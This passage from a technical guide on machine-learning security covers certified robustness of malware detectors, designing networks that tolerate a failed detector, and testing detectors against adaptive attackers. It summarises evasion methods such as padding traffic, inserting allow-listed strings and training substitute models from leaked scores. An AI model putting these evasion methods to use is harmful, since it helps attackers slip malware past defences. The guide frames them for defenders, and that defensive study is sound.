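where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If *p* is 99.5% and 90% of the copies look malicious, the radius is 101 bytes. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions, anywhere in the file.

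No computer could classify every possible copy, so the detector computes a cautious lower estimate of μ from a sample. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. The table shows results on programs from public sources.

| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary detector) | 98.9 | – |
| 90% | 97.1 | 6 |
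| 99% | 98.1 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 |

With 99.5% of each file deleted, the detector correctly classified 91% of test files with a guarantee against any edits of up to 128 bytes. The formula limits this radius to 138 bytes at this setting, even if the detector classifies every copy as malicious, so training a more confident detector cannot extend it much. The designer has to delete more of the file, which eventually reduces accuracy. On a second collection of files, deleting 99% reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% for a radius of only 68 bytes.

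A designer can also lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. This makes it harder to disguise malware and easier to make a benign file look malicious, which few attackers want to do. Huang and colleagues used this method to raise the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy on the first collection.

### Why attackers can exceed the radius

Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of malware signatures and found that 83% of matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could defeat most of them with a change within the 137-byte radius. But attackers can also make much larger changes. Researchers first developed certified radii for images, where a person might notice a large change. Victims of malware do not inspect its bytes, and an attacker can usually add more with almost no effort. The genetic attack described earlier added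 700 KB per file on average, about 5,000 times the radius.

Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting their size, and four of them usually exceeded the radius. Smoothing still helped, as their detector had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks, and the success rate of one that rearranges a program's code fell by 20 percentage points. These test results carry no guarantee beyond the radius, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

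Gibert and colleagues designed a method for larger insertions. It splits a file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. There is nothing random about the vote, so its certificates are certain. An attacker who changes one continuous block of *k* bytes can affect at most

$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{k}{512}\right\rceil+1$$

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. Overwriting a malicious chunk can remove a malicious vote and add a benign one, so the detector is safe if malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ. Inserting new material only adds votes, so a lead of Δ is enough. To stop an insertion from shifting everything after it, the detector first pads each section of the program to a whole number of chunks.

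For example, a 100 KB file has 200 chunks. If 180 look malicious and 20 look benign, the lead is 160, and the certificate covers an insertion of about 81,000 bytes or an overwritten block of about 40,000. It is much weaker against scattered changes because each separate edit counts as affecting two chunks. Overwriting about 40 bytes in different parts of the file would use up the lead, whereas random deletion can cover more than 100.

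With chunks of 1,024 bytes, one of Gibert and colleagues' detectors was 96.5% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 96.7% for the same network without chunks. Its certified accuracy was 95.5% against insertions of 10% of a file's size and 87.5% against insertions of 50%. It fell to zero when the insertion was as large as the original file, because the new chunks could then outvote the old ones. Certified accuracy against overwriting fell to zero when half the file was overwritten. Both limits far exceed the radius of RS-Del, but an attacker can easily double the size of a small program.

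Gibert and colleagues also attacked 500 malicious files by adding up to 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused spaces. A chunk-based detector's accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%, while a random-deletion detector's fell from 97.8% to 73.8%. But Gibert and colleagues deleted only 3% of the bytes, a setting at which the formula gives a certified radius of zero, so the comparison is weak evidence of how RS-Del performs as its designers used it.

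### Choosing between the guarantees

The methods protect against different changes and have different costs.

| | Monotone detector | Random deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Additions that only raise features | Any byte edits, anywhere in the file | Continuous blocks, inserted or overwritten |
| Largest change covered | Unlimited | About 137 bytes at the recommended setting | Less than the file's size for insertions, and half of it for overwriting |
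| Main gap | Removing, disguising or moving features | Larger edits | Larger blocks, or many scattered edits |
| Measured cost | F1 from 48.1 to 38.4 for MalSets | Accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% | Accuracy from 96.7% to 96.5% |
| Computing | One classification per input | At least 1,000 short copies per input | One classification per chunk |

Random deletion takes less computation than classifying the same number of full-size copies, because each copy is much smaller than the original file. At 99.5% deletion, a copy of a 1 MB file contains about 5,000 bytes, so 1,000 copies add up to about five times the size of the original. Processing that much data may be acceptable for email attachments but too slow for a busy network link.

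A small fall in accuracy can mean many more false alarms. If half the test files were benign and all of random deletion's extra errors were false alarms, a fall in accuracy of 2.4 percentage points would mean a rise of 4.8 points in the false positive rate, or 48,000 more false alerts a day for a system that receives 1,000,000 benign inputs daily. A designer should therefore measure the false positive rate separately before adopting any of these methods.

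For malware files, monotonicity addresses the attacker's main advantage, which is that adding material is the easiest change. Its benefit for a NIDS is less clear, and Gimenez and colleagues left network packets to future work. The operator of the office malware can add padding, which raises the byte count, but can also split a message among several connections, which lowers the count for each. A monotone detector covers only the first change. It also cannot treat an unusually short or small flow as suspicious, because its score would then have to fall as a feature increased.

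Smoothing can also work on flow features, usually by adding random noise to the numbers instead of deleting bytes. The radius is then a distance in feature space, and the operator could exceed it by keeping the connection open for ten minutes instead of 4.2 seconds. Before relying on either guarantee, a designer should list the changes an attacker could easily make to real traffic or files and check whether the proof covers each of them.

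## Designing the system around a detector that may fail

Even if a detector has a certified radius or a monotone score, an attacker may make a change that the detector's proof does not cover. A designer can prepare for this by assuming the detector has already failed and working out what the attacker could do next.

### Setting the detection rate to zero

A measured detection rate does not apply to an attacker who has already found a way past the detector, so the designer can plan for that attacker separately:

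1. List what the detector protects, and what the system lets an input do once the detector has labelled it benign.
2. Set the detection rate to zero.
3. Trace what the attacker could reach, how quickly they could do harm, and what would eventually stop them.
4. If the harm is more than the organisation can tolerate, add a control that does not depend on the detector's verdict, and trace the harm again.
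5. Repeat the exercise, assuming that the attacker also defeats whichever control most resembles the detector.

Opening email attachments in isolation reduces the harm from a detector's mistakes, even if the detector doesn't improve. Suppose a mail system delivers attachments that its detector labels benign, and employees open them with all their usual rights. With the detection rate at zero, a single message could give the attacker everything the recipient can reach. If the computer instead opens attachments in an isolated viewer with no network access, a malicious file can damage only the viewer, unless it also contains a way to break out.

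Assuming a detection rate of zero for planning is no reason to switch the detector off. The exercise shows how bad a successful evasion could be, but it doesn't estimate how often one will happen.

### Older principles applied to a learned detector

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computer systems. Papernot (2018) applied them to machine learning in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. Five of them are especially useful for designing a system whose detector may fail.

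Under the principle of **fail-safe defaults**, a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. Papernot's example is a system that withholds predictions made with low confidence. A malware filter could similarly quarantine files with uncertain scores. However, Papernot notes that attackers can adapt to the confidence threshold and can often manipulate confidence directly. He considers it more reliable to check whether similar training examples support the prediction.

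A stricter default applies whatever the model's score, such as barring all unknown programs from the payroll server. The default also has to cover what happens when the detector crashes. The monitors that Ptacek and Newsham described failed open, meaning that traffic kept flowing unmonitored when they crashed. A mail gateway can instead hold attachments until its scanner restarts, but an attacker who can crash the scanner can then stop the company's mail.

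**Complete mediation** means checking every access. A NIDS at the office's internet connection can't check traffic from a laptop on home Wi-Fi or between office computers. In the test on Gmail, the PDF scanner did not check a PDF that Magika had sent elsewhere. A PDF reader could close that gap by refusing to open any file that the scanner had not checked. Papernot also applies the principle to the model's predictions, which attackers can use to train a substitute model.

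**Separation of privilege** means requiring two independent checks before allowing an action. A company might require a second employee to approve any export of the whole customer database, so that an attacker who controls one employee's laptop can't export it alone. Two detectors that use the same features are a poor choice for the two checks, because an attack that evades one may also evade the other.

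**Work factor** is the amount of work needed to get around a control, which the designer compares with the attacker's resources. Papernot points out that an attacker generally has less work to do when the defender commits to a design first, as happens with a deployed detector. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) recommends controls that demand disproportionately more effort from the attacker than from the defender. A limit of 200 customer records per employee per day is fairly easy to program, but a thief with one employee's account would need nearly three years to copy 200,000 records.

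**Economy of mechanism** means keeping protection small and simple. Evtimov and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next received data it was never meant to handle. Improving the individual models did not fix these errors. For a NIDS, the designer could keep the blocking rule simple enough to write in one sentence, such as "cut the connection if a signature matches, or if the NIDS and the laptop's own sensor both raise an alert".

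This last principle is a reason to limit the number of layers. Each layer adds code, false alerts and ways for the parts to interact, so it needs to catch something that the others miss.

### Why layers should differ in what they observe

Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, which miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks in testing. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is

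$$0.1\times0.2\times0.3=0.006,$$

or 0.6%. If an attacker trains a generator that always defeats the first layer, the share rises to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the second layer uses the same features as the first, the generator may defeat both, and 30% of attacks get through. With 100 malicious flows a day, that is the difference between fewer than one success a day and 30.

The 0.6% figure may be too optimistic even without a generator. If *M*<sub>i</sub> means that layer *i* misses an attack, the exact share is

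$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\,P(M_3\mid M_1,M_2).$$

Multiplying the three measured rates assumes that attacks that pass one layer are no more likely than others to pass the next. If the attacks that the first layer misses are hard for every layer to detect, up to 10% of attacks could get through. To estimate the risk, a designer has to measure the second layer on attacks that have passed the first.

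Layers should therefore differ in what they observe, not just in which algorithms they use. A random forest and a neural network that read the same flow record may both accept the same padded connection. A sensor on the laptop that records which program opened the connection provides evidence that padding does not change. A count of the records each account reads from the customer database is even harder to evade, because the thief can lower it only by taking fewer records or spreading the theft over more accounts.

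Evtimov and colleagues also recommend combining different kinds of input, though they say researchers still need to measure how much this burdens attackers and defenders. In the meantime, a designer can check whether a single change to the attack would defeat both layers in any pair. If so, it is safer to count them as one layer.

### Limiting what a missed attack can reach

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access its work requires. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. Together they limit what malware on one laptop can reach, even if the NIDS lets all its traffic through. The detector should be restricted too, because it reads hostile files and may have bugs. It should run in an isolated process with no access to the data it protects. Malware still inherits whatever access its victim needs for work. Exceptions also accumulate,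 for instance when an employee changes jobs and keeps their old permissions.

Signatures and allow-lists can work alongside the model. A signature still catches a known attack if a generator changes only features the signature does not use. An allow-list names the programs or connections the system permits, so it suits a payroll server better than a laptop whose user visits new websites every day. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, favour some hand-written rules because people can reason about how an attacker might get around them.

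Attackers can also use an allow-list to evade detection. Raff and colleagues recount how researchers reverse-engineered a list that the antivirus product Cylance used to avoid false alarms. When the researchers inserted strings from the list into malicious files, Cylance labelled the files benign. An allow-list should therefore accept only exact files or verified publishers, never programs that merely resemble approved ones.

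Evidence from the host can reveal malicious activity that is not apparent from network traffic. If the NIDS records a harmless-looking connection and the laptop's sensor records that a newly installed program opened it, an analyst has reason to investigate. But malware that gains administrator rights may disable the sensor or falsify its reports. The system should therefore raise an alert when a sensor stops reporting, and keep any control that protects valuable data somewhere other than the laptop.

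### Making the detector harder to practise on

A system can return "blocked" or "allowed" without a score, delay its answer, or limit how many inputs each user may submit. Even small disclosures can help an attacker. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on the email filter Proofpoint, which added data about its assessments to the messages it processed. Researchers used that data to train a substitute model, then found emails that evaded the original.

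Hiding the detector's scores does not stop attacks that need only labels. According to NIST (2025), recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, a 1,000-query attack would take ten days from one account or one day from ten accounts.

The system can also stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew everything about the system, so an early cut-off could make their work much harder. However, Papernot notes that it is unclear how to tell an attacker's test queries from ordinary ones. A strict cut-off may also lock out honest users.

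Randomising the detector's verdicts helps less. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) tested a detector that sometimes returned the less likely label. On five datasets, including one of phishing pages, the attack success rate fell by 22.9% on average. But when the attacker sent each test input five times and kept only those labelled benign every time, the success rate differed by only 5.1% from that against a similar detector without randomness.

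Slower responses also have a drawback for the defender. If the NIDS alerts an analyst instead of cutting the connection, a careless attack that it recognised at once may continue for an hour. A reasonable compromise is to block signature matches immediately and delay the learned detector's response, since signatures mostly describe attacks that are already public.

### Finding the attack by other means

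A decoy is an account, file, server or database record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Because benign activity almost never touches it, an alert from a decoy is much more likely to be genuine than one from a detector that examines a million flows. A decoy can also expose an attacker who evades the learned detector, provided the attacker tries to use it. However, an attacker who watches how employees work may learn which accounts and records are real, and one who already knows which file to steal may never come across a decoy.

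Logs let a team recheck past activity when it learns about a new attack. Saltzer and Schroeder called this compromise recording, and Papernot expects it to matter most in systems where anyone can submit an input. Re-analysis works best if the team keeps the original files or packets, because a stored feature vector omits whatever the detector ignored. The logs need protection from tampering, and full packet records take a lot of storage and contain private information. The team may also discover an attack in old logs only after the data has been stolen.

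Making a detector stricter can make this later search harder. In one experiment, Sethi and colleagues tested a detector that separated people from bots by their mouse movements. A stricter version, which accepted only movements close to the genuine training data, reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 88%. But the share of attack inputs that closely resembled genuine data rose from 1% to 23%, leaving less to distinguish them from genuine inputs afterwards. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding the importance of some features so that attackers do not learn to imitate them. A designer could do this with a second detector that reports only to analysts, although the secret might eventually leak.

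Human reviewers can use context missing from the model's features, such as whether an employee is on holiday. If they see only inputs the model is uncertain about, they will miss attacks that it confidently classifies as benign, so Raff and colleagues recommend also checking a random sample of all the model's predictions. If a sample of *n* contains no attacks, we can be 95% confident that the true share of attacks is below about 3/*n*.

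When attacks are rare, this limit is too loose to be very useful. An analyst on the example network who checked 1,000 flows and found nothing malicious could rule out only totals above about 3,000 malicious flows a day, when the real number is 100. Lowering the limit to 100 would require checking 30,000 flows, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Random checks are more practical where attacks are common or each review is quick.

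Finally, the team needs a tested way to return to an earlier version of the detector if an update goes wrong. Papernot suggests trying each update on separate test data and discarding it by default if performance changes too much. Rollback can be difficult. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often depended on the distribution of a model's outputs, so engineers had to run old and new versions side by side, and known vulnerabilities could persist for long periods. The older version may also miss attacks that the newer one catches.

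### The argument for managing the risk without a robust model

All these controls cost money, but Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should change the surrounding system before investing in a more robust detector. Robust models are usually less accurate, and Raff and colleagues estimate that training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured an increase of only about eight to ten times. For many attacks, the attacker also has an easier alternative, or the defender has a simpler remedy outside machine learning.

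To compare the two choices, Raff and colleagues use a simple cost model. An ordinary model has accuracy *A*, and a robust one has the lower accuracy *A* − *z*. A share *p* of inputs are attacks designed to fool the model. An ordinary mistake costs *c*<sub>n</sub>, and a successful attack costs *c*<sub>a</sub>. They assume that every such attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs equally often on all inputs. The two choices cost the same when

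$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p=c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z).$$

Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the robust model can lose at most *pA* in accuracy, where *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks and *A* is the original model's accuracy. If the original is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate. Any extra training cost makes the robust model harder to justify.

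The answer depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack costs ten times as much, the robust model in the same example is worthwhile even if its accuracy falls to about 86.3%.

For a NIDS, the range is much wider. Suppose the ordinary detector is 99.9% accurate and all 100 malicious flows among the day's million are designed to fool it. If a missed attack and a false alert cost the same, a robust detector could make only about 100 more mistakes a day before it stopped being worthwhile. If a missed attack cost 1,000 times as much, it could make about 91,000 more. But analysts would need more than 7,500 hours to review that many alerts, and the cost model doesn't account for limits on their time. A company should therefore decide how many false alerts it can handle before it compares costs.

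Raff and colleagues also examined eight published cases. In one, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a face-recognition system at a Chinese government tax office and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Requiring people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key would have added a check that did not depend on recognising faces. In the Proofpoint case, the researchers fooled one model, but other parts of the email filter still worked.

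### When the detector is the only barrier

The Cylance case is the main exception. Raff and colleagues concluded that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could obtain the product and study it. Many home users also have no security analyst, segmented network or second employee to approve a risky action. The operating system's permissions and a disconnected backup can limit the damage, but they may not stop malware from stealing files the user can open. Making the detector harder to fool directly reduces the harm here. A monotone detector might work well, since the Cylance attack relied on adding benign strings.

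Raff and colleagues consider robust models most useful when attackers can reverse-engineer a deployed product, or when an earlier breach has exposed the model or its data. They advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to other organisations to assess each model individually and strengthen the ones at greatest risk. They expect robust models to become more worthwhile for everyone else over time, because attacking models will become the easiest route as companies improve the rest of their security.

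The argument partly depends on such attacks being rare, and the lack of public reports is weak evidence of that. The zero-detection procedure doesn't need an estimate of how common the attacks are. If the harm is still intolerable after the designer has added every practical control, either the detector has to be robust or the organisation has to remove what the detector protects, for example by taking a database off the network.

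### What official guidance recommends

The latest edition of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025) identifies three promising defences against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that allowed changes cannot alter a model's output. The first two usually reduce accuracy, and formal verification takes too much computation for many large models. According to NIST, how to design models that resist evasion and stay accurate is an open problem.

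The taxonomy also warns against putting a second model in front of the detector to recognise altered inputs, because research it cites found that recognising them is as hard as building a detector that resists them. Evtimov and colleagues had recommended guarding a model with separate defences, mainly because engineers can update these faster than the model. Both points can be true, since a separate filter may be a useful emergency repair for a known attack even if it doesn't stop new ones.

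The taxonomy covers attacks on models but not attacks on the computers that run them, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity guidance. A draft outline, NIST (2026), begins to connect the two by matching attacks from the taxonomy with measures from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The proposed measures include least privilege, system partitioning, event logging, input validation, penetration testing and fail-safe procedures, most of which are also standard in systems without machine learning. The outline's two examples are predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants, so a designer has to adapt it for an intrusion or malware detector.

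This guidance is unfinished. In October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the outline for this kind of model. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for all AI.) The broader *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is a preliminary draft that covers both the use of AI for cyber defence and the protection of AI systems. NIST is reviewing public comments on it, according to the agency's *Cyber SI Profile* page.

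### A company NIDS redesigned

Suppose the example office network belongs to a company with 500 laptops and a database of 200,000 customer records. Any laptop can connect to the database. The NIDS cuts every connection that scores 0.90 or more, and the company has no other way to detect data theft. These figures are invented to illustrate the procedure.

If the detector caught nothing, malware on any laptop could copy the whole database. Automatic blocking also shows the attacker which samples the detector catches, and the attacker can use that to practise evading it. The company decides that it cannot tolerate the database being copied and makes the following changes.

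| Change | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 billing laptops can reach the database, and laptops cannot connect to each other | Which infected laptops can reach customer data | Setting up the network, and updating access when staff change jobs |
| Each billing account can open 200 records a day, and larger exports need a second person's approval | How fast a thief can copy records | Delays to large reports |
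| The database contains 200 decoy records | How long a thief can copy records unnoticed | Removing decoys from reports, and occasional accidental alerts |
| A sensor on each laptop records which program opens each connection | How well altered traffic hides malware | Licences, maintenance and some loss of staff privacy |
| The NIDS cuts a connection only if a signature matches or the laptop's sensor also raises an alert | What an attacker can learn from blocking | Some careless attacks continue until an analyst responds |
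| A separate computer keeps flow records for 90 days | How long a past attack stays undiscovered | About 18 GB of storage, at 200 bytes per flow |
| Engineers keep the previous detector ready and practise restoring it | How long a faulty update stays in use | Staff time for each rehearsal |

The company also raises the detector's threshold. Suppose this reduces the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and the detection rate for careless attacks from 95% to 80%. The NIDS then misses 20 of the 100 malicious flows a day instead of 5, but raises about 180 alerts instead of 1,095. Reviewing them takes 15 hours instead of 91. The company can accept more misses because each one now does less harm, and it can use some of the saved time to investigate alerts from the decoys and laptop sensors.

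Suppose malware evades the NIDS and stays on a laptop for two weeks. On 480 of the 500 laptops, it cannot reach the database. On a billing laptop, it can use the employee's account to copy at most 2,800 records, or 1.4% of the total. If it opens records at random, it will open its first decoy after about 1,000 records on average, or five days at the daily limit. It has about a 6% chance of avoiding every decoy for the two weeks.

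The company then assumes that the malware has also disabled the laptop's sensor. The record limit and the decoys still work, because they are on the database side. But an attacker who stole the database administrator's password could bypass the limit, so the company requires a physical security key for that account as well.

Repeating the procedure for ransomware shows that malware on an ordinary laptop could still encrypt the shared folders its user can edit, and none of the changes in the table would restore them. The company needs backups that the laptops cannot alter, and has to practise recovering from them. If losing 2,800 records is still too much, the company could lower the daily limit to 150. This would reduce the two-week maximum to 2,100, but the billing staff would have to ask for approval more often.

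## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

The company with the redesigned NIDS knows how much harm an attacker could do if the detector caught nothing. It still doesn't know how hard the detector is to evade, so it can't tell how often its other controls will have to stop an attack. To find out, someone has to attack the detector and change the attack each time the detector catches it.

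### Why ordinary test scores don't measure evasion

A detector's score on ordinary test data can be a poor guide to its later performance if an attacker alters inputs. Biggio, Fumera and Roli point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014) that repeating the test on different random subsets does not help, because every subset comes from the same collection. A detector could score 99% on such a test whether an attacker needed to change one feature or a thousand to evade it.

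Adding a fixed set of old evasive samples improves the test only slightly. Suppose a team saves 1,000 altered files that evaded last year's detector, and this year's detector catches them all. Whoever made the files chose changes that worked on the old detector, so the new one may have different weaknesses. Hu and Tan's retrained random forest caught all of MalGAN's earlier output, but none of its new output after the generator trained for one more pass. Old samples are still useful for checking that an update has not brought back a known weakness.

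*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how spammers and filter designers repeatedly adapted to each other. In 2006, spammers began putting their messages into images, which text filters could not read. Filter designers responded by extracting the text from the images and writing signatures for known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both methods, and researchers turned to classifiers that used visual features. Images collected before spammers added noise would have been a poor test of filters that had to handle it.

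### Drawing a security evaluation curve

Biggio and colleagues recommend simulating the attacker's next move before deploying a detector. The tester starts by writing down three things about the attacker:

- The goal might be to get as many malicious files as possible past the detector, or just one particular file.
- The attacker's knowledge may include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the detector's parameters and its verdicts.
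- The attacker's capability covers which inputs they can change, which features they can alter and by how much.

The tester then designs the best attack these assumptions allow and runs it at increasing strength, for example by raising the limit on changed words or added bytes. Plotting the detection rate against attack strength gives a security evaluation curve. An ordinary test measures only the point on this curve where attack strength is zero.

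Biggio and colleagues used such curves to compare eight spam filters, which combined two kinds of linear classifier with four vocabulary sizes. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well. Every filter missed all the spam once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, but some failed much sooner than others. The best under attack was a logistic regression classifier with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, so a designer could have gained some resistance by choosing it, without losing accuracy when there was no attack.

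*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) reports similar curves for Android malware detectors that use 10,000 yes-or-no features. Its white-box attack looks for the fewest feature changes that let malware evade detection. In the table, ICNN and PAD-SMA each add a second model that flags inputs that look altered. PAD-SMA and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give the attack success rate.

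| Detector | Accuracy without attack | False positive rate | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 97.38 | 3.13 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| ICNN | 93.73 | 10.63 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| PAD-SMA | 94.43 | 10.43 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 |
| AT-MaxMA | 94.86 | 9.61 | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 |

On ordinary data, ICNN and PAD-SMA are within one percentage point of each other in both accuracy and false positive rate. With ten changes, the attack evades ICNN 95% of the time but PAD-SMA only 36% of the time. AT-MaxMA resists small attacks better than PAD-SMA but does slightly worse when the attacker can make any number of changes, so which of the two is safer depends on how much the attacker can change.

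The comparison with the ordinary network is less fair, because the other detectors flag about three times as many benign apps. Some of their extra resistance may come from flagging more apps overall. A false positive rate of 10% would also mean about 100,000 false alerts a day in the example network.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of PDF malware detectors by fixing the false positive rate at 0.5%. Their attacker could add keywords to a malicious PDF but not remove any. It aimed for the lowest possible score, because a slightly stricter threshold would have caught files that scored just below the original one. With 5 to 10 added keywords, the attack almost always evaded a linear detector. An attacker who had only a substitute detector trained on 100 PDFs did nearly as well. But each test set had just 500 PDFs, about half of them benign, so a false positive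 rate of 0.5% meant one or two files, too few to set a threshold reliably.

### How published image defences fell

A security evaluation curve is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it, as researchers in image classification learned from a series of failed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and whose designers had argued that they withstood white-box attacks.

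Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. They denied the attacker a useful gradient but left the evasive inputs in place. For example, a defence might round every pixel before classifying an image, which removes the useful gradient just as rounding did in MalGAN. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through such a defence as usual but calculated the gradient as if a step like rounding had left the image unchanged. For defences that behaved randomly, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These and similar techniques completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other.

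Athalye and colleagues also listed checks that can reveal when a test attack fails but a better one would succeed. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, and random guessing should not find evasive inputs that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should raise it to 100%, since the attacker could then replace the image completely.

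This last sign can mislead in security, where the rules may forbid some changes but allow any number of others. A monotone detector that caught the original file would still catch it after MalGAN added every function on its list, so a success rate of zero would be correct.

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new image defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and still greatly reduced the accuracy of every one. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, and often targeted the one or two parts that a complicated defence depended on. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded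 that testers have to tailor the attack to each defence.

One defence in the 2018 study, a form of adversarial training, still classified 47% of altered images correctly. It was one of two defences in the study that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

### Recent tests of malware detectors

PAD-SMA's history is similar. In its designers' tests, its accuracy stayed above 83% against 15 gradient attacks that could make any number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time when they targeted only its main classifier, and 94.56% of the time when they were designed to fool its second model as well.

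They also found that a careless conversion step can make a detector look strong. Gradient attacks designed for images produce fractions, which the tester has to round to 0 or 1 for yes-or-no features. With conventional rounding, one such attack beat an undefended neural network at most 49% of the time. The same attack succeeded every time with a rounding method that made the largest changes first and stopped as soon as the malware evaded detection. The experiments show how much the detectors' resistance depended on the attack, but they used only feature vectors, so they don't show how often working malware would evade detection.

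Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a Windows malware detector that adapts to new malware every month. The detector converts each file into an image and classifies the image. PGD, the gradient method described earlier, could change every pixel slightly and evaded the original detector every time. MalGuise changes the program itself in ways designed to preserve its function. It used the detector's scores but had no access to its parameters, and it succeeded 13% of the time on average.

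Training the detector against MalGuise reduced that attack's success rate to about 5% but gave no protection against PGD. Training against PGD made PGD much less successful but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. At a 2% false positive rate, the best of the detectors trained on small PGD changes missed 70% of malware when the changes were four times as large, while the equivalent detector trained on the larger changes missed 9%. A team that had tested only with the attack it used in training would have overestimated its detector's robustness in both cases.

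### Mistakes that spoil the results

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper contained at least three. In more than half, the account of what an attacker might do was at least partly inadequate.

Old data is a familiar problem in intrusion detection. IDSGAN and many later attacks used NSL-KDD. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) traces that dataset's records to traffic emulated on a military network for a 1999 competition. A detector that resists attacks on those records may fail on a modern office network, where the normal traffic and the attacks differ. Arp and colleagues recommend adding recent data to any test that uses a well-known dataset.

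When a detector's benign and malicious training samples come from different sources, it can learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognising malware. Arp and colleagues trained the Android detector DREBIN on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detector caught 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in eleven apps were benign. A Google Play web address was one of the strongest signs of a benign app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

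Training on files newer than the test files also makes a detector look better than it is. This can happen when a team splits several years of malware at random, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did with apps from 2011 to 2018. Li and colleagues instead updated their detector with one month's files and tested it on the next month's malware. The order matters because between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month had not appeared in the month before.

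A test set with an unrealistically high share of attacks understates the proportion of alerts that will be false. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign inputs. If half the test inputs are malicious, 99% of its alerts are genuine, but in the example network only about 1% would be.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the generator was badly trained. The GAN may have learned from a poor substitute detector or produced the same output for every input. The simplest check is to run the same attack against a detector known to be vulnerable. When MalGuise did badly against Li and colleagues' detector, they ran the same software against an older one and succeeded more than 90% of the time, as MalGuise's designers had. This made it less likely that a fault in the software explained the poor result. GAN training also depends on its random starting point, so a tester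 should train several GANs and report the most successful.

Researchers also calculate success rates in different ways. Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 malicious files before the attacker alters them and 400 afterwards, and still misses the other 200. The attack's success rate is 60% when measured over all the files, but 50% when measured over the 800 the detector originally caught. If 100 of the 400 newly evasive files no longer work and are not counted as successes, the second rate falls to 37.5%.

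How an evaluation counts apps flagged as suspicious can change its conclusion. In the attack that ignored PAD-SMA's second model, that model flagged nearly 97% of the altered apps as suspicious. Excluding those apps gives the attack a success rate of 100%, while counting them as caught gives 3.32%.

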